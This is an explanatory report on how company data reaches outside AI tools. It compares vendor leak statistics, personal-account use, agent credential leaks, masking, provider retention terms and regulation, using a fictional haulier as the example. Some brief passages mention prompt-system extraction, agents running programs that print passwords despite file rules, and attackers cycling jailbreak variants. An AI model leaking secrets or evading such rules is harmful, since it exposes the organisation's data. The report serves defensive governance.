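Three security firms publish regular figures on the data their customers' staff send to AI tools, and each collects its data differently. Netskope inspects web and cloud traffic. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) draws on records of data movements, such as uploads and copying, at 222 companies. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) relies on a browser extension, which misses phone apps and programs that call a model directly. Harmonic's full-year 2025 total appears in SecurityBrief's *ChatGPT drives bulk of enterprise generative AI data risk* (2026).

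| Firm and period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Prompts and copy-paste actions involving data that the customer's own rules mark as sensitive | 39.7% of interactions |
| Harmonic, April–June 2025 | Uploaded files with sensitive content | 22% of files |
| Harmonic, April–June 2025 | Prompts with sensitive content | 4.4% of prompts |
| Harmonic, all of 2025 | Prompts with company-sensitive data | 2.6% of prompts |
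| Netskope, year to October 2025 | Breaches of the customer's data rules | 223 a month in the average organisation |

Netskope's average organisation sends 18,000 prompts a month, so its figure works out at very roughly 1.2%. Cyberhaven's is more than 30 times higher.

Most of that gap probably comes from the different definitions. If Calder marked all its contracts as sensitive, Maya's question about leaving Brandt would count in Cyberhaven's total, even though Calder bought the assistant to answer such questions. Netskope would count the question only if it broke a rule. Netskope's figure is also too low for the market as a whole, because half of the organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI tools and so can't record violations.

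Files show higher rates of sensitive content than prompts, partly because they are longer. If every 100 words had an independent 1% chance of containing something sensitive, a 100-word prompt would have a 1% chance and a 5,000-word file about 39%.

Harmonic's figure for prompts fell from 8.5% in late 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) to 4.4% and then 2.6% in the table. The samples grew from tens of thousands of prompts to 22.4 million, so the fall is poor evidence that staff became more careful. Not all of these prompts reached a model. Harmonic's chief executive, Alastair Paterson, said that in most cases the customer's software had blocked the request or warned the user.

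Netskope found that violations doubled in a year while prompts rose sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by about two-thirds. It takes this as a sign that firms are missing leaks. A lack of rules would explain a low count, but it would explain a falling rate only if coverage had got worse. New users may instead be asking about more ordinary things.

The firms agree more closely on what leaks. Source code made up 42% of the violations Netskope recorded, and code was also Harmonic's largest category, at 30%. A haulage firm has few developers, so regulated personal data, second in Netskope's count, and legal text, second in Harmonic's, should concern Calder more.

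### How much goes through personal accounts

Many staff use AI tools through accounts that their employer can't see or close. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual breach report, measures this. The report covers more than 31,000 security incidents, but its AI findings rest on a separate set of 858,440 alerts from software that watches for data leaving a company, according to the browser security firm LayerX. Verizon says that 45% of employees regularly use AI, "authorized or not", as quoted in The National Law Review (2026). LayerX says that shadow AI has reached 45% of the workforce, but Verizon's wording includes authorized use.

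LayerX's own data appear in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), since Akamai has bought the company.

| Source | What it measured | Personal share |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | People using AI on company devices | 67% |
| Netskope | People using AI, latest figure | 47% |
| Akamai | Conversations | 47% |
| Cyberhaven | Use of ChatGPT | 32% |
| Harmonic | Sensitive prompts | 17% |

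Someone who opens a personal account once a month counts as much as a daily user in a tally of people but adds very little to a tally of prompts. LayerX and Cyberhaven also have different customers. LayerX found that more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations were under personal identities, about twice Cyberhaven's share.

LayerX found that 14.4% of the conversations under corporate identities used a personal subscription with a work email address. Adding these conversations to the 47% puts about 55% of conversations outside employer-managed licences.

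Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) reports that 64.5% of the activity on personal accounts is work. The figure is based on 1.9 million minutes of conversation, which a language model classified as business, personal or ambiguous. Harmonic concludes that a firm that governs only its own accounts governs a minority of the work.

Judging by its numbers, the opposite seems true. Personal use took up 13.3% of all minutes, and 45.4% of that, or 6% of all minutes, was on free or personally paid plans. If those minutes are the 35.5% of activity on such plans that wasn't work, the plans accounted for about 17% of all minutes, and work on them for 11%. Work made up 74.6% of all minutes, so roughly 15% of work was on personal accounts. Ambiguous conversations could raise that share to about a quarter. This is still a lot of contracts and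 emails, but most of the work was on accounts that employers pay for.

### What people and breached firms report

Surveys can cover home computers and phones, which the monitoring products mostly can't. The National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe polled 6,500 people in seven countries, and 43% said they had shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. The headline applies the 43% to all workers, but the text seems to apply it only to AI users, who were nearly two thirds of the sample. If so, the share would be about 28% of everyone polled.

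In an average month, Netskope catches only 3% of AI users breaking a data rule. This result and the survey's can both be right, since the survey didn't limit its question to one month or rely on a filter to detect violations. Respondents also have their own idea of what is sensitive.

For IBM's yearly study of breach costs, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), the research firm Ponemon Institute interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 13% reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. Among the 13%, 97% lacked what the report calls "proper AI access controls". In its press release, IBM (2025) describes them as having no such controls in place. The report's wording is broader because it would also cover a company with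 a weak login.

The 13% is about 78 organisations, and all but two or three of them lacked proper controls. The next edition, IBM (2026), covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), 21% of them, about 126 organisations, reported an AI-related breach, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls. The most common causes were compromised connections or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each.

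Every organisation in the study had been breached, so the 13% and the 21% are not rates for companies in general. Without a comparison group of firms that had not been breached, the study also can't support IBM's 2025 statement that ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached.

The 2026 edition allows a weaker comparison within its sample. Only 40% of all the organisations applied access controls to their AI models and data. Among the roughly 476 without an AI-related breach, about half lacked controls, compared with 92% of those that had one. The difference is large and in the direction IBM suggests. But the two questions differed because only one asked about "proper" controls, and respondents whose assistant has just been broken into are more likely to call its controls improper.

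Changes between years are also hard to interpret, because Ponemon studies different organisations each time. It selects them by judgement, so no margin of error can be calculated. Incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% of the sample to 43%. Some of that increase may be real, but some may come from the change of sample or from firms starting to look for shadow AI.

### Secrets that software sends

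Suppose a Calder developer asks a coding agent why the invoicing program can't reach its database. The agent opens the program's configuration file, which contains the database address, user name and password. The agent's software adds the file to the prompt, so the password goes to the router and the provider, although the developer never pasted it. The software usually resends the earlier conversation with each step, so it may send the password nearly 30 times in a 30-step session.

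An agent can send passwords and keys to an outside model without any attack, because a file it needs may contain them. Netskope notes that such credentials often turn up in code samples and configuration files. They made up 12% of violations in its European data, according to DigiWorld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*, but that figure doesn't separate what people pasted from what agents picked up.

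This kind of leak is likely to become more common. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) found that 55.5% of developers at its customers used a coding assistant in June 2026. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, developers started it an average of 6.45 times a day per machine. Ten developers at that rate would start about 320 sessions in a working week. If one session in a hundred opened a file with a live password, about three passwords would leave the company each week. Other staff are exposed too, because desktop assistants can read local files, such as a list of logins in a folder an employee asks one to tidy. The number of people using desktop assistants grew 43% between January and June.

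Rules that forbid the agent to open certain files help a little, but the agent can still run a program that prints the password, as happened with the agent skills that Chen and colleagues studied. It is safer to keep live passwords out of the agent's reach. The invoicing program can fetch its password from a vault when it starts, so that the file holds only the password's name. The agent can work under a separate account that opens a test database. Calder should replace any live password that an agent has already sent.

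### An inventory and classes of data

Calder can't set rules for tools it doesn't know about. Its network logs show which AI sites staff visit, browser records can show which account they use, and expense claims show subscriptions that staff bought on their own. In IBM's 2026 sample, 29% of organisations regularly checked for unapproved AI.

Harmonic found that six of the 671 applications it analysed accounted for 92.6% of potential exposure. The rest are harder to govern because some, such as Canva and Grammarly, are ordinary programs with AI built in, and blocking everything labelled AI would break them.

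Next, Calder sorts its data into classes and decides where each may go.

| Class | Example | Where staff may send it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The published price list | Any tool |
| Internal | Depot procedures | The approved assistant |
| Confidential | The Brandt contract, customer records | The approved assistant, through named providers |
| Secret | Passwords, medical notes | No outside model |

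Classifying data helps only if different data gets different labels. Cyberhaven had to exclude from its analysis customers who had marked all their data as sensitive, and a label that applies to everything doesn't help staff choose a tool. A file's label also doesn't carry over when someone copies a paragraph out of the file, so some products, including Cyberhaven's, record where copied text came from.

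Training staff isn't enough to keep internal documents out of public AI tools. News outlets reported in early 2026 that a US government official had put internal documents from CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, into one of these tools. The documents were unclassified but not meant for public systems. Akamai describes the official as highly trained and the upload as part of routine work.

### Filters and what they miss

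A filter checks text before it leaves and can warn the user, block the request or replace the sensitive part. The simplest kind looks for patterns. A random string of the right length passes the check digit test for a payment card number one time in ten, and the test for an international bank account number about one time in 97. Such tests remove most false alarms caused by parcel numbers.

Other filters look for words on a list, such as the name of a secret project, or compare the text with fingerprints of protected documents. The software fingerprints every short run of words in a document, so it catches a pasted clause but not one that someone has reworded.

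Akamai notes that people also share information in pieces. Maya could ask on Monday about notice periods in warehouse contracts, on Tuesday about a fee of €40,000, and on Wednesday how to tell a supplier that Calder is leaving. A filter that checks one prompt at a time would let all three through, but anyone with the whole conversation could work out the plan.

### Masking a customer record

Calder can use placeholders for names and numbers as well as for keys, which is called masking. Suppose a colleague of Maya's wants a payment reminder and pastes in this invented record:

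> Nordkyl in Gdynia, account 48213, owes €212,400 and is 63 days overdue. We carry their insulin to Malmö every Tuesday. Their finance director, Anna Lindqvist, asked for more time because of her surgery on 14 May.

A filter that finds names, places in addresses and account numbers would send this:

> PERSON-1, finance director of COMPANY-1 in CITY-1, account NUMBER-1. Owes €212,400, 63 days overdue. We carry their insulin to Malmö every Tuesday. She asked for more time because of her surgery on 14 May.

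Each remaining detail narrows the search. Suppose 5,000 companies could plausibly be Calder's customers. If one in 100 ships medicines, one in ten of those ships to Malmö and one in five of those ships insulin, only one company is left. It has one finance director, whose name is probably on its website. Even though the software did everything it promised, the provider, or a thief who copied the prompt, then knows that she had surgery and that her company is late paying its debts.

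Vaguer wording helps. "Medicines to Sweden" might leave ten companies instead of one. But the reminder doesn't need the cargo, the route or the operation at all:

> Write a polite reminder to a customer who owes AMOUNT-1, is two months late and has asked for more time.

The software fills in the amount and the name afterwards, and the letter is just as good. Calder should also restart its placeholder numbering in each conversation. If COMPANY-1 always meant Nordkyl, a provider that kept the prompts could collect everything staff had asked about that company.

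Masking works here because the task hardly depends on the customer's details. Deciding whether to keep carrying Nordkyl's goods on credit would require the real details, so that question should go only to a provider Calder trusts with the unmasked record.

### Whether bans or approved tools reduce leaks

The press reports on Samsung's ban appeared within days of it, too early to show whether uploads fell. Harmonic has long argued that bans fail because staff switch to their own devices and networks. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) repeats the argument but gives no figures to support it. The argument is plausible, but Harmonic also has a commercial interest in making it because it sells an alternative to blocking.

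Netskope has the best numbers in favour of blocking. Nine in ten of its customers block at least some AI tools. The number of AI applications it tracks grew fivefold in a year, to more than 1,600, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope credits the blocks for this slower growth. However, the average organisation is unlikely to have taken up five times as many tools without them, and the count doesn't measure how much data went into the eight.

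The case for approved tools rests on a similar before-and-after comparison. Over the same year, the share of AI users with an employer-managed account rose from 25% to 62%, and the share using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%. But the number of AI users tripled, so the number using personal accounts rose by about 80%. For every 100 AI users at the start, 78 used a personal account, and a year later 141 out of 300 did. The increase might have been larger if employers had offered no approved tools.

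Staff also have to want to use the approved assistant. The share of users who switch between work and personal accounts rose from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that the work version lacks something. Harmonic suggests that people use the personal account because it is already logged in and has their old conversations. It also found that sales and marketing staff accounted for 28.6% of the time spent on free accounts but only 10.1% on enterprise ones, perhaps because some of them were never given a licence.

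None of these reports compares similar groups of staff with and without a ban or an approved tool. Calder could do this itself by giving the new assistant to half its depots in January and the rest in April, then comparing how much flagged text each half sent to unapproved tools in between. It would also need an anonymous survey, because the logs would show no flagged text from a depot where everybody had moved to their own phones.

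## What contracts, laws and official guidance require

When an employer moves staff from personal AI accounts to an approved assistant, a different contract covers their prompts. Contracts and laws are good evidence of what a provider has promised or must do, but finding out whether it does so takes tests like Dragos's, in which someone opened links from prompts marked for zero data retention. The terms also determine what a customer can demand and how much it can recover.

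### Business accounts and personal accounts

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibits the company from training models on what business customers submit or receive. OpenAI has made a similar promise since March 2023 for data sent to its API. Both companies make an exception for customers who opt in. Anthropic's customers can opt in through a single setting, described in its *Service Specific Terms*, so Calder should limit who can change it.

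| Service | Training on the data | Ordinary retention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days |
| Claude for Work | Only if the customer opts in | Until someone deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer for some features |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Business | Not by default | Until the user deletes the chat |
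| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |

Personal Claude users who allow training on their chats let Anthropic keep copies, without identifying details, for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models already trained.

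The terms that apply depend more on the account than on the product. A Calder developer who uses Claude Code with a personal Pro subscription is under the consumer terms, while a colleague who uses the same program with the company's API key is under the commercial terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* distinguishes paid from unpaid use, so Google's promise to paying customers may not cover a developer trying out an idea on a free plan.

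The 30-day period also has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps prompts and answers for up to two years if its software flags them as breaking its usage policy, and the safety scores for up to seven. If Maya clicks the thumbs-down button on an answer about Brandt, Anthropic keeps the data attached to her feedback for five years. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company stores transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on staff computers for six years by default, in a system that lets employers review what staff did. Employers can set a shorter period. In ChatGPT Enterprise, the shortest period an employer can set is 90 days, according to OpenAI.

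### Reviewers, subcontractors and breaches

Providers scan prompts for misuse, and people may read some of what the software flags. Anthropic restricts this to a small group of approved reviewers and records each access in a log that they cannot alter, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An older copy of Google Cloud's documentation allowed authorised employees to assess flagged prompts, but customers who paid by invoice were exempt from having their prompts logged for this purpose.

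Customers have limited control over subcontractors. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, Anthropic gives notice before a new subcontractor receives personal data, and a customer who doesn't object within 15 days has agreed. If a customer objects, the two sides must look for a solution, but the customer can't block the subcontractor outright. Anthropic remains liable for its subcontractors, up to the overall liability limit in its commercial terms.

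For most claims, Anthropic owes no more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost business. If Calder paid €3,000 a month, it could recover at most €36,000, which is less than the fee for leaving the Brandt contract. The customer is also responsible for everything done through its account and must tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has compromised the account.

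Anthropic promises to report a security breach within 48 hours of learning of it. The addendum covers only breaches that affect personal data, so the deadline wouldn't apply if a thief took only Calder's lowest acceptable fee. If personal data is affected, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Calder 72 hours to tell its regulator. Under European regulators' guidance, that period starts when Anthropic informs Calder, so the regulator might not hear until five days after Anthropic learned of the breach. A router between the two companies could add more time.

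The addendum also lists "None" under special categories of personal data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health records. The customer record that mentioned Anna Lindqvist's surgery contains such data, so Calder would need to keep records like it out of its prompts or agree on different terms first.

Calder reaches its models through a router, so it may have no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. In that case, Calder depends on what the router and each provider behind it have promised.

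### What zero data retention leaves out

A customer has to ask Anthropic for zero data retention, and the arrangement applies to one organisation account at a time. If Calder opened a second account for a trial, that account would have ordinary retention until Anthropic changed it.

The zero-retention arrangement excludes many features because they work by storing data. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and it can keep data from its code-running tool for 30 days. Its MCP connector, which links Claude to other systems, follows the ordinary retention policy. If Calder used it to connect Maya's mailbox, zero retention would cover her typed question but not the emails. The chat interfaces of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans aren't eligible either.

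Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features. A developer who adds file uploads to Calder's assistant would usually see no error and might not realise that Anthropic now keeps the files. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for American health data, the API does return an error for most excluded features. Calder could get similar protection by having its gateway reject requests that use features outside its own arrangement.

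OpenAI also requires approval for zero retention, which does not cover stored conversations, uploaded files or its hosted document index. Calder could therefore have zero retention for every question while OpenAI kept the whole index until Calder deleted it. OpenAI may store encrypted data derived from a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model, to process repeated text faster.

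Even with zero retention, Anthropic may keep flagged content or anything the law requires it to keep. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so a person can review them.

### Retention for the strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, even for customers with a zero-retention agreement. A clause in its Service Specific Terms allows the requirement for these "Covered Models" to override such agreements. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works.

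OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach on 19 August. Customers keep the prompts on infrastructure they control, automated software looks for patterns across them, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. The promise is more conditional than the announcement suggests, because OpenAI reserves the right in its documentation to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, with written notice.

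Anthropic later announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Alerts go to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must then provide staff to handle them. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period is still 30 days, and the zero-retention option for the Fable models is temporary and open only to eligible customers.

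Keeping prompts also has a security benefit. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A provider that keeps no records is less likely to notice a thief using Calder's key. If the records are in the customer's own cloud account, the customer has to protect them as it does its own logs.

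### The order to keep deleted chats

Legal exceptions to deletion promises can affect millions of people who have done nothing wrong. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and it and other newspapers in the case wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

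The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers, except for API requests with zero retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the Edu plan for universities. A small firm paying for the Team plan, a business product, therefore still had its deleted chats preserved. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it continued to hold a limited set of data dating from April to September.

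The case shows that a deletion period depends on events the customer can't control or predict. It doesn't show that OpenAI lied about deletion, since its policy already allowed longer storage where the law required it. Zero retention protected API customers better than a 30-day promise because there was no stored text for the order to preserve.

Anthropic's commercial terms have a comparable exception for court orders. Anthropic would normally have to tell the customer about a required disclosure and cooperate with efforts to narrow it, which gives the customer some chance to object. The clause covers disclosure, so it might not help against an order that only requires Anthropic to keep data.

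### Critical infrastructure as a legal category

An enterprise AI platform does not usually count as critical infrastructure in law. In the United States the term covers systems so vital that their loss would seriously harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety, and the government groups them into 16 sectors. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, instead imposes duties on organisations of a certain size in listed sectors, such as energy, health and banking.

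Calder has 600 staff, well above NIS2's usual size threshold of 50 employees. But the directive's road transport entry covers traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, not ordinary hauliers. Calder would probably be outside the directive unless it also ran a parcel service, because postal and courier services are listed. National laws can go further.

An organisation covered by NIS2 must protect the network and information systems it uses for its operations or services, which can include an AI platform. The organisation's duties include access control, backups, incident handling and supplier checks, and it must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The directive doesn't apply to Calder directly, but a medicine maker covered by NIS2 might write security requirements into its contract with Calder because it has to check its suppliers.

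The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A bank that buys an AI assistant has to enter the supplier in a register of technology contracts. If the assistant supports an important function, the bank also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. European regulators can supervise the largest suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

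US requirements vary by sector. Banks must tell their regulator about serious computer incidents within 36 hours, electricity companies must follow mandatory standards for systems that could affect the grid, and hospitals must protect electronic health records. In each sector, the level of concern about an AI platform depends on what it is connected to. At a power company, an agent that can change control room settings is a much more serious concern than a chatbot that drafts press releases.

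### Protecting the platform as if it were critical

IBM advises firms to treat identity as critical infrastructure by giving login systems the same resilience, governance and monitoring as their core infrastructure. It also advises them to govern AI chatbots at least as strictly as other business software. The advice imposes no legal duty. IBM sells products for this, but the advice does not depend on them.

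For Calder, the advice would add five things to an ordinary software purchase:

- **An owner.** One named person can decide to shut the platform down at night without calling a meeting, and a deputy can do so when that person is away.
- **An inventory.** Calder's list of connectors and keys also covers models and suppliers, and someone updates it whenever Calder adds a tool.
- **Tested recovery.** Calder keeps copies of the system prompt and the index outside the platform and practises restoring them. A backup made after someone planted a file would restore the file as well, so the test should include rebuilding the index without documents added after a chosen date.
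- **Logging.** The records go to a system that the platform's own administrators cannot edit.
- **A way to switch it off.** Calder can disable the mailbox connector alone, or everything at once, and staff know how to find a contract by hand in the meantime.

The last item is the easiest to neglect because it seems simple. Revoking the router's key stops new answers, but a connector's token may still work, and a scheduled agent may have its own key. Calder will find these only if it switches the platform off at a quiet time and looks for anything still running.

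### Official guidance on credentials, injection and data

The main official guidance is voluntary for a company like Calder. The US standards agency NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The framework recommends that organisations assign responsibility for their AI systems, keep a list of them, be able to deactivate them and plan for failures at suppliers. This is close to the advice on critical systems, but NIST describes the results to achieve and lets each organisation choose its methods.

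*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the UK's NCSC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, gives operational guidance to organisations that run AI systems built by someone else. It recommends multifactor authentication for administrators and separate roles for users and administrators. OWASP focuses more on the application itself, and advises developers to keep credentials out of the system prompt because a user may get the model to reveal the prompt.

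OWASP, NIST and the NCSC all accept that prompt injection may succeed, but they emphasize different responses. OWASP recommends combining filters, restricted permissions and human approval for risky actions. NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning suggests that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. The NCSC goes furthest in questioning whether some systems should use a language model at all. Damianakis and Psounis found that the attack categories in NIST, OWASP and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI have little in common beyond the division into direct and indirect injection, so a firm that has worked through one list can't assume it has covered the others.

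A 2025 information sheet from CISA and its partners recommends tracking where data came from, checking its integrity with digital fingerprints, classifying it and deleting it securely. These measures help against planted documents but help less with text that staff paste into outside chatbots. For that, OWASP's advice to train users and check a provider's terms on data retention and model training is more useful. Calder could reasonably use NIST's framework to assign responsibilities, the agencies' instructions to secure its own servers and OWASP's list to secure the assistant.

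### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on how it is used. An assistant that explains contracts is not normally high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants or assigns routes to drivers based on their behaviour probably is, because the Act lists recruitment and behaviour-based task allocation as high-risk uses.

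Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection by name, though an injected instruction is plainly an attempt to change a system's output. The Act sets no acceptable rate of successful attacks.

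A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. Calder's plan to delete the text of prompts after a few weeks might still be lawful, because the Act requires logs of events and not necessarily a copy of every conversation. Calder would have to check what the system's logs contain before deleting anything.

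These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The GDPR, NIS2 and DORA are unaffected, so a firm that leaks personal data through its assistant in 2026 can't rely on the delay.

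### How strict the rules should be

The argument for strict treatment is that one login can open a lot and a firm can recover little afterwards. Strict rules are also easier to introduce before staff depend on features the firm would have to remove.

Harmonic objects to bans because customer data can end up in personal tools when staff lack convenient approved ones. Willing (2026) gives the same warning in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*. CX Today reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's strongest models because of the 30-day storage rule. If an employee at one of these firms had used a personal Claude account instead, Anthropic would have kept the chat until the employee deleted it. The GDPR doesn't ban 30-day storage as such, so some of those firms may have been following their own policies or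 promises to clients.

Neither article measures how many people switch to personal accounts, and the traffic records and surveys don't settle the question. But the objection applies mainly to rules that staff notice, such as blocking a model Maya relies on or asking her for approval ten times a day. She loses nothing if Calder replaces its keys automatically, sends prompts only to named providers, or limits what the mailbox connector can do, so Calder can enforce those controls strictly right away. Before blocking a tool, Calder should find out what people use it for and have the approved assistant do that job.
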